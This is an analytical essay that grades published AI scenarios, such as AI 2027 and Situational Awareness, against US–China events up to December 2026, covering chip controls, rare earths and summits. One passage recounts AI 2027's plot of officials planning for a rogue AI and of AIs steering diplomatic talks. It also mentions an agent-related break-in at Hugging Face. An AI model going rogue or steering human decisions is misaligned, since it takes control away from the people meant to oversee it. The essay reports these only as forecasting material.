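| Work | Offered as | Claim about US–China relations | Verdict on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021) | Forecast | The United States imposes sweeping AI chip controls | Hit, in October 2022 |
| Magistad (2023) | Forecast | The decade's early years move towards blocs and confrontation | Mostly a hit, but with truces |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Forecast | China's best company is about six months behind in mid-2026 | Roughly a hit |
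| *AI 2027* | Forecast | Beijing pools its laboratories from mid-2026 | Miss, unless it is only late |
| *AI 2027* | Forecast | China has about 12% of world AI compute in mid-2026 | Cannot be judged, because estimates conflict |
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Forecast | China obtains key American breakthroughs by mid-2026 | Cannot be judged, because a theft could be secret |
| *Situational Awareness* | Forecast | A US government AGI project begins by 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due |
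| *AI 2027* | Forecast | China steals a leading model's weights in February 2027 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027* | Forecast | The two countries make a deal in 2028 or 2029 | Not yet due |
| *Global Trends 2040* (2021) | Illustration | Close trade with rivalry, or separate blocs, by 2040 | Not yet due |
| *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* (2025) | Illustration | China invades Taiwan in late 2026 | Had not happened |
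| *AI Global Scenario-Planning* | Illustration | One of four futures within two years | Cannot be judged, because it has no start date |

The hits mostly extend trends that were already visible, while the clear miss is a decision by one government to change course.

### What the writers overlooked

Most of these writers did not foresee China using rare earths as leverage, but Hoover's team did. Its "Downward Spiral" scenario includes China "suspending or cutting off supply" of critical materials. In a list of driving forces, Magistad also warns that depending on China in one field could reduce American leverage in another, such as chips. This is close to what happened in October 2025, except that China used its minerals while it was still behind in technology, whereas in the scenario it took the lead first. Minerals play no part in *AI 2027*'s US–China plot, although they were Beijing's quickest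 way to answer the chip controls.

None of the earlier scenarios expected Beijing to keep better American chips out of China. *AI 2027* allowed for about a million legal imports of weak Nvidia chips, equivalent to 250,000 H100s. OpenAI's team considered looser export controls, which may have been good foresight if it wrote before Washington approved H200 sales. In "Great-Power Happy Hour", Hoover's team imagined advanced countries being comfortable selling to China. All three assumed that China would take whatever chips it could get.

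The meetings between the two presidents are probably the largest omission. *AI 2027* mentions a summit only in June 2028, by which time the AIs are steering the talks. None of the works describes what happened in 2026, when Trump and Xi met three times while the chip dispute grew worse. The scenarios tended to portray relations as either good or bad, which left little room for managed rivalry.

*AI 2027* comes closest to foreseeing accidents by AI agents. Its officials plan for a rogue AI in August 2027, though they think it unlikely, and in October a leaked warning leads foreign governments to demand a pause. The actual break-in at Hugging Face happened 13 months before those officials start planning. In the story Washington turns Beijing down, but in September 2026 Bessent proposed an alert system.

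These works also share a point of view, since American institutions or authors based in the United States wrote nearly all of them, apart from the commentary on OpenAI's futures. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the idea of a US–China race for dominance is largely Western and does not match China's approach to AI. The absence of the national effort fits this criticism, but China's heavy spending on its own chips suggests that the rivalry is real.

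### How much a small sample can show

Only four of the forecasts in the table have come due with a reasonably clear outcome, and three of those were right or nearly right. Even if the four were a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 95%.

A larger record comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review that has graded 69 of its own forecasts about AI in general, made from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%. Even with 69 forecasts, the uncertainty range around that rate is about 36% to 59%. Most were one-year forecasts, which are easier than predicting relations between two governments several years ahead.

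These works are a biased sample. People remember "What 2026 Looks Like" largely because it aged well. If 100 people wrote scenarios and each had a 10% chance of looking prescient by luck, about ten would look prescient, and readers would mostly hear about those ten. Authors also grade their own work more often than outsiders do, and they choose which claims to count. Finally, a warning can prevent the event it predicts. If *AI 2027* persuades laboratories to protect their weights and no theft takes place, its forecast of theft will look wrong.

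The record of earlier scenarios can still help improve later ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because forecasts do not show how decisions change outcomes, and it recommends conditional questions. In 2024, for example, forecasters could have asked whether Beijing would let its companies buy H200s if Washington offered them. To answer, they would have had to consider what China wanted as well as what the United States might refuse to sell.
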